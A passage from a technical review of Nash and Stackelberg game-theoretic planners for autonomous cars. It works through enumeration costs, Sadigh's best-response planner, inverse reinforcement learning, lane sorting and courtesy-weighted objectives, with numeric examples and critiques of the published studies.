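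The search also reveals ties, and the programmer must decide how to break them. Kataria and colleagues adopt the optimistic rule, but their published pseudocode keeps whichever tied response it tested first. To follow the rule, it would need one more comparison between the leader's costs under the tied responses.

### How quickly the list grows

Checking a single choice per car takes little computation, but a plan usually consists of several choices in a row. With m actions available at each of T steps, a car has m^T plans, and two cars have m^(2T) pairs of plans. Five actions over three steps give 125 plans per car and 15,625 pairs. Over six steps, each car has 15,625 plans and there are about 244 million pairs. If a computer needs a microsecond per pair, checking them all takes 16 milliseconds for three steps and about four minutes for six, which is far too long for a merge. Adding cars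 also multiplies the combinations, and three cars with three-step plans already have nearly 2 million.

Designers have mostly kept the list short by giving each car one decision per planning round. Yoo and Langari's drivers choose a lane, and separate controllers then compute the steering and acceleration. Kataria and colleagues let the car choose an acceleration but hold it constant for the whole 1.5-second prediction. If each car had five accelerations to choose from, there would be 25 pairs to check. If each car could choose again at each of the fifteen prediction steps, it would have about 30 billion possible plans.

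### Comparing Nash and Stackelberg lane changes

In *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Hang, Lv and colleagues limit only the lane choice to a few options, which are left, right or unchanged. Acceleration varies continuously for both cars, and the other car cannot change lane. The planner finds the best acceleration for each lane and then compares the lanes, so it enumerates the lanes and solves a continuous problem for each. In the companion paper with the bus example, Hang and colleagues solve the combined problem with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. This method handles continuous choices but doesn't guarantee the exact optimum.

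The cost function combines safety, comfort and travel efficiency. A normal driving style weights them at 50%, 30% and 20%, a conservative one at 70%, 20% and 10%, and an aggressive one at 10%, 10% and 80%. Hang and colleagues simulated a merge and an overtaking manoeuvre with each style, solving the game once for a Nash equilibrium and once with the ego vehicle as Stackelberg leader.

In the merge with the normal style, leading lowered the ego vehicle's safety and efficiency costs by 22% each and its comfort cost by 20%. In the overtaking manoeuvre, the safety cost fell by 31% and the efficiency cost by 27%. The paper reports a 34% fall in comfort cost, but its figures of 191 and 142 give 26%. The leader gained partly by waiting, and in the merge it changed lane after 5.36 seconds instead of 5.04, with a gap of 18.9 metres instead of 18.1. With the aggressive style, the gap increased more,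 from 13.8 metres to 16.5.

These cost reductions are weak evidence about real traffic, because the other car in the simulation was a modelled follower. A leader facing such a follower should have a total cost no higher than at a Nash equilibrium, apart from ties. That guarantee covers one decision, not a whole drive, so the simulations add some evidence, but the result was likely from the start. The reported costs are also the ego vehicle's alone, and leading could have raised the other driver's costs, as it did in the merge with continuous speeds.

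The companion paper varied the other driver's style instead. When the ego vehicle tried to pass a slow car, an aggressive driver in the next lane accelerated and the ego vehicle stayed behind. A normal driver let it in, and a cautious one let it in sooner. Hang and colleagues set these styles in advance, whereas later planners try to estimate them on the road.

### Two leaders at a junction

In September 2026, Kataria and colleagues used enumeration to control their small cars, which approached the junction on fixed straight paths. They first ran 100 simulated trials of each scenario and checked the software in a virtual version of the car. On the real cars, the controller ran 100 times a second, which left 10 milliseconds for each decision. The slowest decision took 0.76 milliseconds, and the Stackelberg controller's average was below 0.3 milliseconds.

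If the computing time is proportional to the number of pairs, the controller could check about 13 times as many pairs, or 3.6 times as many accelerations per car. This is not enough to let each car change its acceleration once during the prediction, because with five accelerations that would multiply the number of pairs by 25.

When one car acted as leader and the other as follower, the physical cars crossed in the same order as in simulation, where their centres stayed at least 1.26 metres apart. When both acted as followers, both stopped. When both acted as leaders, each planned as if the other would yield, and the physical cars collided.

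Kataria and colleagues report that the two-leader case ended safely in simulation, with one car yielding, and they attribute the collision to noisy estimates of position and speed. However, the minimum distance they give between the two cars' centres in simulation is 2.3 centimetres. Cars at one-tenth scale are roughly 40 centimetres long, so unless that number is a misprint, the simulated cars overlapped too. Sensor noise may have made things worse, but the conflicting roles seem enough to explain the collision, and better sensors would not remove that conflict.

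The cars coped better with a driver who ignored the game. When the other car drove through at constant speed, the ego vehicle gave way even as leader. When the other car approached and then braked unexpectedly, the ego vehicle went ahead as leader once the junction was clear, but stayed stopped as follower or when using the Nash controller. The follower was safe but made no progress, much like the frozen robot in predict-then-plan. The tests involved two cars, no steering decisions and no human drivers, so they show that the calculation is fast enough for a small set of manoeuvres, but not that it is safe on a road.

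### What falls between the options

Limiting each vehicle to a few options can make the planner's answer depend on how the designer spaced them. Take the merge with continuous speeds, where the leader's best choice was a = 0.4 and the driver responded with h = −0.8. Suppose the ego vehicle may now choose only 0, 0.5 or 1, and the driver only 0, −0.5 or −1. If the ego vehicle chooses 0.5, the driver's best response with continuous speeds would be −0.75. This is halfway between −0.5 and −1, so both options give the driver the same cost, 1.25. Under the optimistic rule, the planner assumes the driver will choose −1, predicts a cost of 0.50 for itself and chooses 0.5. Under the pessimistic rule, it assumes the driver will choose −0.5, predicts a cost of 1.25 and chooses 0 instead, at a cost of 1.

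Neither prediction for 0.5 is right, because a driver who could choose −0.75 would do so, giving the ego vehicle a cost of 0.81. The coarse menu created the tie. Steps of 0.1 give 121 pairs, including the true solution. The pessimistic rule finds it, but the optimistic rule chooses 0.3 because of another tie.

Coarse options also make decisions unstable. If merging and waiting have nearly equal payoffs, a small change in a measured speed can reverse the choice, and a planner that decides many times a second may switch back and forth. Kang and Rakha accumulate payoffs over successive rounds so that a slight change doesn't overturn an earlier decision. This presumably makes the planner slower to react when the other driver really does change behaviour.

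A short list of manoeuvres leaves out some useful ones. A car that holds one acceleration throughout its prediction cannot plan to speed up and then brake. It may end up doing so after replanning, but it cannot account for that in advance. A planner that chooses only between merging and waiting cannot edge towards the lane marking to see whether the other driver makes room. The designer can add that manoeuvre, but must then decide how far the car should edge, how fast, and when it should give up. A planner that treats the whole trajectory as continuous makes those decisions itself, but it can no longer check every alternative.

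## Planning through the driver's best response, 2016 to 2018

A planner can search continuous trajectories without listing them if it can calculate which small change would improve its current plan. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) showed how to calculate that change when a human driver will react to the plan. In simulation, the car found manoeuvres that nobody had listed in advance. It merged in front of a driver to slow the driver down, blocked two lanes to push a driver into a third, and backed up at a junction so that a driver would go first. Sadigh's thesis describes the full method.

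### From a full game to a best response

The full game that Sadigh set aside is one of incomplete information. Each player sees the cars' positions and speeds but knows only its own reward function. The driver and the car would each have to infer from the other's motion what the other is trying to do, and each might act partly to shape the other's beliefs. According to Sadigh, solving this game takes too much computation to be practical, even when positions and actions are discrete.

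Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, adds another objection. When two players want different things, the game has many equilibria, so even a planner that could compute them all couldn't identify the one the driver had in mind. In the two-choice merge, for example, it couldn't determine whether the driver expected to go first.

Dragan, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, had earlier avoided the problem by assuming that the person and the robot share a goal. In one online study, 234 people solved routing puzzles with a simulated robot. The teams finished faster when the robot recomputed the best joint plan each time the person reached a target than when it kept its original plan. Another robot handed objects to people, who were assumed to choose the most comfortable grip at that moment without considering where they had to put the object down. The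 robot held each object so that the comfortable grip would also suit the next step. The handover was already a two-level problem, but both levels had the same goal. Drivers, however, have their own destinations, and one driver can gain at another's expense.

The driving planner therefore gives the driver a separate cost function and simplifies the game in three ways. The researchers estimate the driver's cost function beforehand, and the car treats the estimate as correct. The car plans over a short horizon and replans after every step. The driver predicts the car's motion and responds as well as possible, without trying to influence the car.

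The planner makes the strong assumption that the driver correctly predicts the car's plan. A driver watching a car hold its lane cannot know that it will start to turn in half a second, yet the modelled driver can begin braking before the turn. A short horizon reduces this error because the driver has less to foresee, but it also makes the planner miss later consequences, such as the driver braking only once the car has settled in front. Sadigh writes that the planner would need a longer horizon on real roads, where the assumption would be harder to defend.

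Control engineers call the simplified problem an underactuated system, meaning that the controller can move some parts only indirectly, as a crane operator swings the load by moving the trolley. Here the automated car sets its own steering and acceleration, but it can affect the human driver's only through how the driver responds to it. Sadigh accepts that the model would fail with an adversarial driver. Fisac and colleagues later objected that treating the driver as a pure follower can make the car too aggressive.

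### Estimating the driver's cost function

The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to find the driver's cost function, J_H, that best explained recorded driving. Sadigh built it as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the road edges, distance from the middle of the lane, the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, heading relative to the road, and closeness to the ego vehicle. The closeness feature peaks at the ego vehicle and falls smoothly with distance, more slowly along the vehicle's heading than across it. It therefore penalises a driver ten metres behind the ego vehicle more than one ten metres to the side.

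People chose the features by hand, and only the weights came from data. One person drove in the simulator among several automated cars that followed precomputed routes and ignored the driver, who had nothing to gain by trying to influence them. The demonstrations therefore came from exactly the situation the follower model describes, and they couldn't show how people behave around cars that might give way.

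The learning method assumes a noisily rational driver. The probability of a response h is proportional to exp(−J_H(a, h)), so responses with much higher costs than the best one are very unlikely, while responses with similar costs are about equally likely. The method then searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. This search is difficult because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability of one trajectory depends on the costs of all the others.

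Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid this by examining the cost only near the recorded trajectory, where they approximate it with a quadratic. Written for costs, their formula is:

log P ≈ −½ gᵀC⁻¹g + ½ log det C + constant,

where g is the gradient of the driver's cost with respect to h at the recorded trajectory, and C is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the cost curves. The first term is highest when the recorded trajectory lies at the bottom of a valley in the cost, and the second grows as the valley gets steeper. The recorded trajectory only has to be better than its neighbours. Levine and Koltun's example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is not the best one.

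Suppose the driver in the merge has the cost wh² + (a − h − 2)², where w is unknown, and brakes by 1 while the ego vehicle holds its speed. The gradient is then 2 − 2w, which is zero at w = 1. But the formula gives its highest value at w = 1.27, because a larger weight also makes the cost rise more steeply around its minimum, and a single observation provides no information about how much the driver's choices vary. If the driver's braking over many such merges averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate converges to w = 1.

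### Differentiating the driver's response

The total derivative of the ego vehicle's cost, given earlier for the merge, has the same form for whole trajectories:

dJ_E/da = ∂J_E/∂a + (∂J_E/∂h)(dh*/da).

Software can compute both partial derivatives from the formula for J_E. The factor dh*/da, the change in the driver's best response when the plan changes, is difficult to compute because h*(a) has no formula of its own. The planner could estimate it by slightly changing each number in the plan and solving the driver's problem again. But a five-step plan with a steering command and an acceleration command at each step contains ten numbers, so every gradient would require solving the driver's problem ten more times.

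Implicit differentiation avoids this. At the driver's best response, no small change in h can lower the driver's cost any further, so the derivative there is zero:

∂J_H/∂h (a, h*(a)) = 0.

This holds for every nearby plan as well as the current one. If a changes slightly, h* has to change by just enough to keep the left-hand side at zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to a gives:

(∂²J_H/∂h²)(dh*/da) + ∂²J_H/∂h∂a = 0.

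Solving for the unknown factor gives:

dh*/da = −[∂²J_H/∂h²]⁻¹ ∂²J_H/∂h∂a.

The planner multiplies this by ∂J_E/∂h to get the influence term in the total derivative. This calculation requires only one solution of the driver's problem and some matrix algebra.

The mixed derivative, ∂²J_H/∂h∂a, measures how much a change in the car's plan alters the driver's incentive to brake or steer. The Hessian, ∂²J_H/∂h², measures how sharply the driver's cost rises away from the best response, and the sharper the rise, the less the driver reacts. For the merge, where J_H = h² + (a − h − 2)², the Hessian is 4 and the mixed derivative is −2. This gives dh*/da = 0.5, which matches the slope of the explicit solution h*(a) = (a − 2)/2. Tripling the driver's penalty for changing speed, from h² to 3h², would raise the Hessian to 8 and reduce the response to 0.25.

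The influence term is therefore sensitive to errors in the learned cost function. With the weight of 1.27 estimated from a single merge, dh*/da would be 0.44 instead of 0.5. Recorded driving shows what the driver did, but the planner must predict how the driver would have acted if the car had moved differently. Unless the recordings contain enough similar situations, the prediction depends heavily on the features the researchers chose.

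For whole trajectories, dh*/da is a matrix. One entry might be how much harder the driver brakes now if the ego vehicle steers further left three steps from now. Such entries exist because the modelled driver knows the whole plan, which a real driver would have to guess.

At the Nash point of the merge, a = 2/3, the total derivative is 2/3, as before, so the leader reduces a. Sadigh's planner chooses how far to reduce it using L-BFGS, a standard search method that estimates curvature by comparing gradients at successive points. Suppose it first tries a = 0.6, where the gradient is 0.5, down from 0.667. The gradient has fallen by 0.167 over a distance of 0.067, a slope of 2.5, so it should reach zero after a further 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, at a = 0.4, which is the Stackelberg solution.

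The second step is exact because the costs in the merge are quadratic. With realistic costs, the search has to solve the driver's problem again for each new candidate plan. Computing the curvature exactly would require third derivatives of the driver's cost, but L-BFGS doesn't need them. Sadigh describes the planner as close to real time.

### Where the derivative misleads

The derivation requires a smooth cost function. Sadigh's hills and squared differences are smooth, but a rule that assigns 1,000 to a collision and zero to a near miss is not. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it can't steer the search away from a collision before the cars overlap.

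The Hessian must also be invertible. It isn't if the driver is indifferent between neighbouring responses that all share the driver's lowest cost. The point where the derivative is zero must be a minimum, since the derivative is also zero at a maximum.

Even with a smooth cost, the driver's best response can jump. A driver stuck behind the ego vehicle may do best to pass on the left under one plan and on the right under a slightly different one. The derivative of the best response describes small adjustments to the option the driver currently prefers, but doesn't show when that preference is about to switch.

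The formula also doesn't account for limits on what the driver can do. If the driver in the merge is already braking as hard as possible, lowering *a* can't produce more braking, but the formula still gives 0.5. Methods that handle such limits came later.

The leader's search can stop at a local optimum, a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. For example, merging ahead of a driver and merging behind are both reasonable, but most of the plans between them would hit the driver's car. A gradient search that starts with merging behind will therefore usually stay there, whereas enumeration would compare the two. Starting the search from several plans helps but takes more computation.

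Finally, the planner predicts only the most probable response, although the learning method assumes that drivers vary. In the merge with w = 1, the noisy driver's choice has a standard deviation of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the expected cost of every plan. The best plan is therefore still a = 0.4, but its expected cost rises from 0.80 to 1.05. With a steep collision penalty, the best plan would change, because a driver who brakes less than expected could raise the cost far more than one who brakes harder would lower it. Sadigh calls planning with a probabilistic driver model an important next step.

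### Ten people in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner in three scenarios, first with simulated drivers and then with people. In the control condition, the car's reward function favored driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, the car also received a reward when the other driver took a particular action.

| Extra reward for | What the car did | Result with ten people |
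|---|---|---|
| The driver going slowly | Merged in front of the driver | Lower squared speed, F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| The driver moving left or right | Straddled two lanes ahead of the driver | Position shifted in the rewarded direction, F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| The driver crossing a junction first | Backed up slightly | More people crossed first, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

The driver's learned cost function explains these manoeuvres. Collision cost is high near the automated car, so when the car moves in front of a driver, the modelled driver can reduce that cost by slowing down. When the car is across two lanes, the third lane is the lowest-cost way past. When the car backs up at the junction, it moves the high-cost area out of the driver's path, which lowers the driver's cost of going.

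None of these calculations treats the car's motion as a signal. The modelled driver crosses first because the way is clearer, but a person may also read the car's backing up as an invitation to go. The planner may therefore have succeeded in the study partly for a reason its model leaves out, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two reasons.

The ten participants, eight men and two women, had held driving licences for at least two years. They used a steering wheel and pedals and saw the road from above. In the first scenario, they kept accelerating in the control condition, but in the experimental condition they braked when the car merged in front of them. In the second, both lateral positions differed from the control condition, with p below 0.0001 for the left and below 0.001 for the right. In the third, p was below 0.0001.

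An F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation the conditions don't explain, and values of 228.54 and 55.58 are very large. The 160 and 227 in brackets reflect repeated measurements of the same ten people. The results are therefore strong evidence that the car changed how these people drove in this simulator, but weak evidence about how much drivers in general would react.

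Sadigh plotted each group's driving alongside that of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. People moved in the intended direction, but their responses also differed from the simulated driver's. This is less serious when the car only needs a driver to slow down than when it needs a precise gap, since a gap that opens too late or is too small could cause a collision.

More importantly, the experimental car was rewarded for the effect that Sadigh measured, while the ordinary car was not rewarded for making anyone slow down, change lane or cross first. The comparison therefore shows that a planner can find actions that influence people, but not that planning as a leader helps a car reach its destination or does better than predict-then-plan. A fair test would give both planners the same reward function and change only how they predict the driver.

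Dragan's summary is easy to misread on this point because it describes the study's baseline as treating the person as an obstacle. According to the thesis, the two conditions differ in their reward functions, and its hypothesis is also about the reward function's effect.

In simulation, the car also merged in front of drivers when its aim was only to reach its own goal faster. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the work, provides some evidence on the missing comparison. It reports that a car using the best-response model was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. This is more direct evidence about the value of leading than the three statistics, although the car's efficiency doesn't measure what the driver loses.

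The study also used one cost function for everyone. In the thesis, Sadigh warns that some drivers would not brake when a car merges in front of them, and then develops a planner that probes a driver's style before relying on it.

### Moving drivers to make room on the road

Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, later argued that influencing individual drivers could also improve traffic as a whole. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) had already tried this in simulation in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*. Automated cars that can communicate can follow one another closely in a platoon. When automated and human-driven cars are mixed at random, many automated cars follow a human-driven car and must keep a longer distance. The planner therefore influences human drivers so that the automated cars are grouped together.

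Let p be the share of cars that are automated, L the length of a car, D the normal following distance and d the shorter distance within a platoon. In random traffic, a car can use the short distance only if both it and the car ahead are automated, which has probability p². The average length of road per car is then:

L + p²d + (1 − p²)D.

If all the automated cars travel together, nearly every one of them can use the short distance, and the average falls to:

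L + pd + (1 − p)D.

Lazar and colleagues give an example with L = 4, D = 30 and d = 11, presumably in metres. If half the cars are automated, each car takes up 29.25 metres on average in random traffic and 24.5 metres after sorting. Sorting therefore raises the number of cars in a kilometre of lane from about 34 to about 41, an increase of 19%. The largest possible increase with these distances is about 20%. In theory, sorting could at most double capacity, and only if cars had no length and left no space between them.

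Lazar and colleagues use a common traffic formula in which congestion delay grows with the fourth power of traffic volume divided by capacity. At the same volume, raising capacity by 20% multiplies the delay by (1/1.2)⁴, or about 0.48, which cuts it roughly in half.

They also proved that when cars within each lane stay in random order, the best arrangement has at most one lane with both kinds of car. The worst arrangement has the same mixture in every lane. Most of the work is therefore moving each kind of car into its own lanes, which the automated cars do in three phases.

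In the first phase, automated cars move to their assigned lanes. Each one plans its lane change by predicting how a human driver will respond, so it can enter a small gap if it expects the driver behind to slow down. In the second phase, the automated cars clear human drivers out of the lanes reserved for automated cars. An automated car with a human driver behind it slows down until the driver loses patience and moves to the lane on the right. In the third phase, automated cars in the remaining mixed lane form platoons, partly by swapping places with cars from the fully automated lanes.

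With two lanes and the distances above, their formula gives perfect ordering a benefit of at most about 9% over the best lane assignment alone. The third phase may be worth skipping on some roads, since it requires delicate manoeuvres around human drivers for a fairly small gain.

The simulation had 20 cars on a two-lane road and ran for 200 time steps. Each automated car planned five steps ahead and accounted for its influence on only one human driver. It treated the actions of all other cars, including automated ones, as fixed, because the nested problem takes so much computation. Even so, the simulations used four processors and up to 36 gigabytes of memory on a computing cluster.

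Capacity mostly fell between the level for random traffic and the theoretical maximum. A few runs exceeded the maximum because its formula is only approximate for as few as 20 cars. Capacity came closer to the maximum in traffic with fewer automated cars and stayed closer to the random level in traffic with many. Lazar and colleagues attribute this to each car planning alone and around only one other car.

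The human drivers in these runs were simulated too, with reward functions from the 2016 work, so they responded much as the planner predicted. Lazar and colleagues caution that differences between real people could greatly affect performance. If a driver refused to change lane, for example, the automated car would keep travelling slowly in front of them and hold up everyone behind. The capacity measure wouldn't include that loss, because it is calculated as if every car were already travelling at its normal speed.

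## The charge of aggression and the models that answered it, 2018 and 2019

The planner that Sadigh and colleagues built in 2016 could cut in front of a driver to make the driver brake. Within two years, some of its designers saw this as a problem. Fisac and colleagues, who include three of the 2016 paper's four authors, argued that the planner assumes drivers know things they don't. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) looked at the car's goals instead. A selfish cost function need not bother anyone if the planner only keeps clear of predicted traffic, but once the planner can work out how to make people move, the same function leads it to cut them off. Dragan is a co-author of all three papers.

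### What the modelled driver has to know

The 2016 planner models the other driver as a pure follower who foresees the ego vehicle's whole plan and accommodates it. Fisac and colleagues call such foresight "hardly realistic" except over very short horizons. If a driver closing at 5 metres per second starts braking a second later than the planner predicts, the gap will be about 5 metres shorter than planned.

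Fisac and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-lane highway. The ego vehicle's objective favoured the left lane and a position ahead of the other car, and its target speed was slightly higher. A manoeuvre succeeded if the ego vehicle passed the other car and merged in front of it.

In one test they gave a 2016-style planner a two-second horizon and started its search from three trajectories for each car: full left, full right and straight on. The simulated driver was given the ego vehicle's plan, as the planner assumes. The ego vehicle still failed to overtake, with or without the influence term. It sped up behind the driver, who accelerated to avoid a collision. They then had the driver hold 24 metres per second regardless of what the ego vehicle did. At every step the planner predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second, and the ego vehicle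 had to brake abruptly.

Fisac and colleagues take these results as evidence that the information assumption does more harm than a short horizon or a poor local optimum. The second test fits that reading better than the first, in which the driver did know the plan. In the first test, the short horizon is a likelier explanation. A lane change takes about 1.5 seconds in their simulation, and overtaking needs two lane changes plus the time to pass, so a two-second plan ends before the car benefits from overtaking. They could not extend the horizon further because the planner was already too slow to run in real time.

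### A game solved backwards from five seconds ahead

Their remedy splits planning between a strategic planner, which looks five seconds ahead using a crude model of the cars, and a tactical planner, which looks half a second ahead using a detailed one.

The strategic planner solves a game of ten half-second steps, working backwards from the last. This is the feedback Stackelberg solution that Simaan and Cruz introduced in 1973, except that the driver is noisily rather than perfectly rational. The driver sees the ego vehicle's action in the current step but not its later plans.

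Let s be the current state of the two cars and s′ the state that their actions lead to. L_E and L_H are the two players' costs for the current step, and V_E and V_H are the costs already recorded for the rest of the game from s′, which are zero after the last step. Written for costs, the procedure for each state is:

1. For every pair of actions, compute the driver's total cost: Q_H(a, h) = L_H(s, a, h) + V_H(s′).
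2. Turn these costs into probabilities: P(h | a) ∝ exp(−β Q_H(a, h)), where a higher β means a more predictable driver.
3. Average the ego vehicle's cost over the driver's possible responses: Q_E(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) [L_E(s, a, h) + V_E(s′)].
4. Choose the a with the lowest Q_E, and record both players' expected costs as V_E(s) and V_H(s).

The planner does this for all states and then moves one step earlier.

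The important difference from the 2016 planner is that V_H(s′) depends on what the ego vehicle will choose to do once the cars reach s′, regardless of what it planned earlier. The driver can use this, for example by closing a gap now, which may lead to a state in which the ego vehicle chooses to stay behind. The driver and the ego vehicle can therefore each influence the other over the five seconds, although the ego vehicle still moves first within each step.

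The computation grows with the number of states times the number of ego actions, driver actions and steps. Doubling the number of steps doubles the computation, whereas enumerating whole plans would square it. The obstacle is the number of states, because the detailed model needs eight numbers to describe two cars, and 20 values for each would give 25.6 billion states. Fisac and colleagues therefore kept only the distance between the cars, their difference in speed and the ego vehicle's position across the road, which gave about 74,000 states. A second version also let the driver change lane and had about 227,000. If each car had, for illustration, 25 actions, the larger version would need 1.4 billion evaluations.

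A computer can process all the states of one step in parallel, but Fisac and colleagues still computed the game in advance and stored the results in a table. They give no running times. Each kind of road would need its own table, and every additional car multiplies the number of states.

The tactical planner then optimises a trajectory of five 0.1-second steps, adding V_E at the final state to its cost. This term lets the planner favour positions whose benefits come after the half-second plan ends, which the plan alone could not account for. It might favour the right lane, for instance, because the ego vehicle can overtake from there.

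| Manoeuvre | Tactical planner alone | With the five-second value |
|---|---|---|
| Easy merge, starting ahead of the driver | Merged slowly | Merged quickly |
| Hard merge, starting behind in the right lane | Passed the driver but never merged | Passed and merged in front |
| Overtaking, starting behind in the same lane | Accelerated, then braked and stayed behind | Overtook in the version where the driver keeps to the left lane |

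While overtaking, the ego vehicle reached 39.94 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour), about 5 metres per second above its target. The planner was meant to correct undue aggression, but when the model allowed the driver to change lane, the ego vehicle first tailgated to press the driver into moving over. It used the right lane only if the driver stayed put. Fisac and colleagues point out that how aggressively the car drives depends on the objective its designers choose, and this one rewarded being ahead.

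### Leaving out the influence term

In all three manoeuvres the tactical planner ignored the influence term, so it didn't have to compute how the driver's best response changes. It used iterated best responses instead, replanning against its latest prediction of the driver's path until the two plans settled. As in the merge with continuous speeds, this leads to a Nash equilibrium rather than the leader's plan. The complete planner therefore acts as a leader in the five-second game but more like a Nash player within each half second.

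When Fisac and colleagues put the influence term back, both versions of the planner collided in the hard merge because the ego vehicle moved left before passing the driver. The version with the driver fixed in the left lane became similarly aggressive when overtaking. In other situations the term made no difference.

They read the collisions as support for their objection to the pure follower. But the term acted over only half a second, and their simulated driver correctly predicted the ego vehicle's motion for the next half second. On that timescale the driver had roughly the information the model assumes, so the model must have been wrong in some other way too. It may have misrepresented the driver's objective, since the tactical planner assumed the driver had a five-second value like its own, while the simulated driver was apparently a simpler short-term optimiser. The derivative may also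 have predicted more braking than the driver could produce.

Lowering β also makes the strategic planner more cautious, because it relies less on the driver responding rationally. In the simulation, the ego vehicle overtook at β = 1 but stayed behind when β was below 0.3, because the modelled driver became too likely to do something dangerous. In the two-choice merge, if the ego vehicle goes, yielding is worth 10 more to the driver than going. A noisily rational driver then fails to yield about once in 22,000 merges at β = 1, but 27% of the time at β = 0.1. The ego vehicle does best to go if β is above about 0.14, and otherwise to give way. These thresholds depend on the scale of the payoffs, so the 0.3 applies only to that simulation. *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving* (2024) later combined a feedback Stackelberg game with the same kind of noisy driver,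 for a car in which the planner and a person share the controls.

### Charging the leader for the driver's trouble

Sun and colleagues kept the 2016 driver model, in which the driver simply best-responds, and changed the ego vehicle's cost function:

J_E = J_self + λ max{0, J_H(a, h) − J_alt}.

J_self is the ego vehicle's ordinary selfish cost, and J_alt is the cost the driver would have incurred in an alternative situation. Any extra cost the ego vehicle causes the driver is multiplied by a courtesy weight λ and added to J_self. Making the driver better off than in the alternative does not reduce the ego vehicle's cost. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, which holds that people feel losses more strongly than gains. They also considered adding the driver's whole cost, but that would penalise the ego vehicle for costs it did not cause and might make it too timid.

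They propose three alternatives: the ego vehicle isn't there, it does everything it can to help the driver, or it carries on as before. In the merge with continuous speeds, the driver would pay nothing in the first two cases. In the third, the ego vehicle holds its speed, the driver brakes by 1, and J_alt is 2. The selfish leader's plan of 0.4 costs the driver only 1.28, so under the third definition the courtesy term is zero and the leader changes nothing. With J_alt at zero, the leader's best plan becomes a = (1 + 2λ)/(2.5 + λ):

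| Courtesy weight λ | Ego change a | Driver change h | Ego's selfish cost | Driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.86 | −0.57 | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.11 | −0.44 | 1.43 | 0.40 |

The choice of alternative had a similar effect in the simulations. When a driver wanted to turn right across the ego vehicle's path, the ego vehicle yielded under the first two definitions and went first under the third. In lane changes, the ego vehicle left the driver more room when λ was higher, and when the driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind the driver instead of in front.

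A car that was very courteous to one driver could inconvenience others. In one scenario, an obstacle blocked the ego vehicle's lane, and it had to wait for an oncoming driver. The ego vehicle backed up to keep the car behind it from pulling out and delaying that driver. The courtesy term counted only the oncoming driver, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that being courteous to many people at once remains difficult.

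To test whether people drive this way, they used 153 recorded lane changes from Interstate 80 in California. From 100 of these they learned cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning, once with four selfish features and once with courtesy added. On the other 53, the courteous cost function gave trajectories closer to the recorded ones and left more space for the driver behind. The improvement on these new lane changes is meaningful because an extra feature will always help a model fit the data it learned from. It is less clear that the feature measures courtesy. Adding it cut the learned weight on speed by a factor of about 100 and raised one of the comfort weights by a similar factor, which suggests that the features overlap heavily.

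Sun and colleagues solve the problem by alternately fixing one car's plan and optimising the other's. If the driver's plan stays fixed while the ego vehicle's is optimised, the influence term disappears here too, and the method converges to a Nash equilibrium of the game with courteous costs. In the merge with λ = 1, that would give a = 1 instead of 0.86. The "selfish" car in their comparisons may therefore not have been a true leader either.

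Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, kept the ego vehicle as leader but made the follower noisily rational. They defined courtesy as keeping the other driver's likely behaviour close to what it would be without the ego vehicle. In simulated roundabout entries, a courteous car sped up to get out of the way if it was already ahead and braked if it was behind. On average, courteous cars kept 10.3 metres from the other car, compared with 8.7 for selfish ones, and their interactions lasted 4.4 seconds, compared with 4.6.

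Wang and colleagues also estimated motives from 219 recorded pairs of drivers at three roundabouts. Courtesy was the dominant motive 49% of the time for drivers entering at an American roundabout with stop signs, 31% at one with yield signs, and 14% at a German one with yield signs. They attribute the difference between the two yield-sign figures to culture, but each figure comes from about 25 pairs at a single roundabout, whose layout could matter as much as its country. At the roundabout with stop signs, a driver who brakes because the sign requires it will also look courteous. Compared with assuming selfishness, estimating each driver's mixture of motives gave a moderate gain, reducing the squared error of one-second trajectories by 19% for entering drivers and 3% for those already inside. Assuming pure courtesy increased the error in both groups.

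Including courtesy in the objective does not necessarily stop the ego vehicle from driving aggressively. In *How Shall I Drive?* (2019), the car had a "gracefulness" objective but still learned "passive-aggressive motions that gently force the other agent to yield" at a junction.

### Drivers who care about each other's rewards

Sun and colleagues made the leader considerate and left the driver selfish. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, let both care about the other, using social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. It is an angle φ, and a player maximises:

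cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other's reward.

At 0 degrees the player is egoistic. At 45 degrees the player weighs both rewards equally, which psychologists call prosocial, and at 90 degrees the player is purely altruistic. A player at −45 degrees is competitive and wants the largest possible lead over the other. In laboratory studies, about 40% of people are classified as egoistic and about 50% as prosocial.

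Schwarting and colleagues' model solves for a Nash equilibrium. They introduce the Stackelberg game only as a first intuition, with cars taking turns at a four-way stop, and then reject it because it is often unclear in traffic who leads. Instead, they let the leader and follower readjust to each other until neither wants to change. To avoid iterating, they solve the KKT conditions for all the cars together, with the safety constraints included. The solution is only a local equilibrium, so a very different trajectory might still suit one of the cars better. The model has no leader and no influence term, although *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes it as a Stackelberg game.

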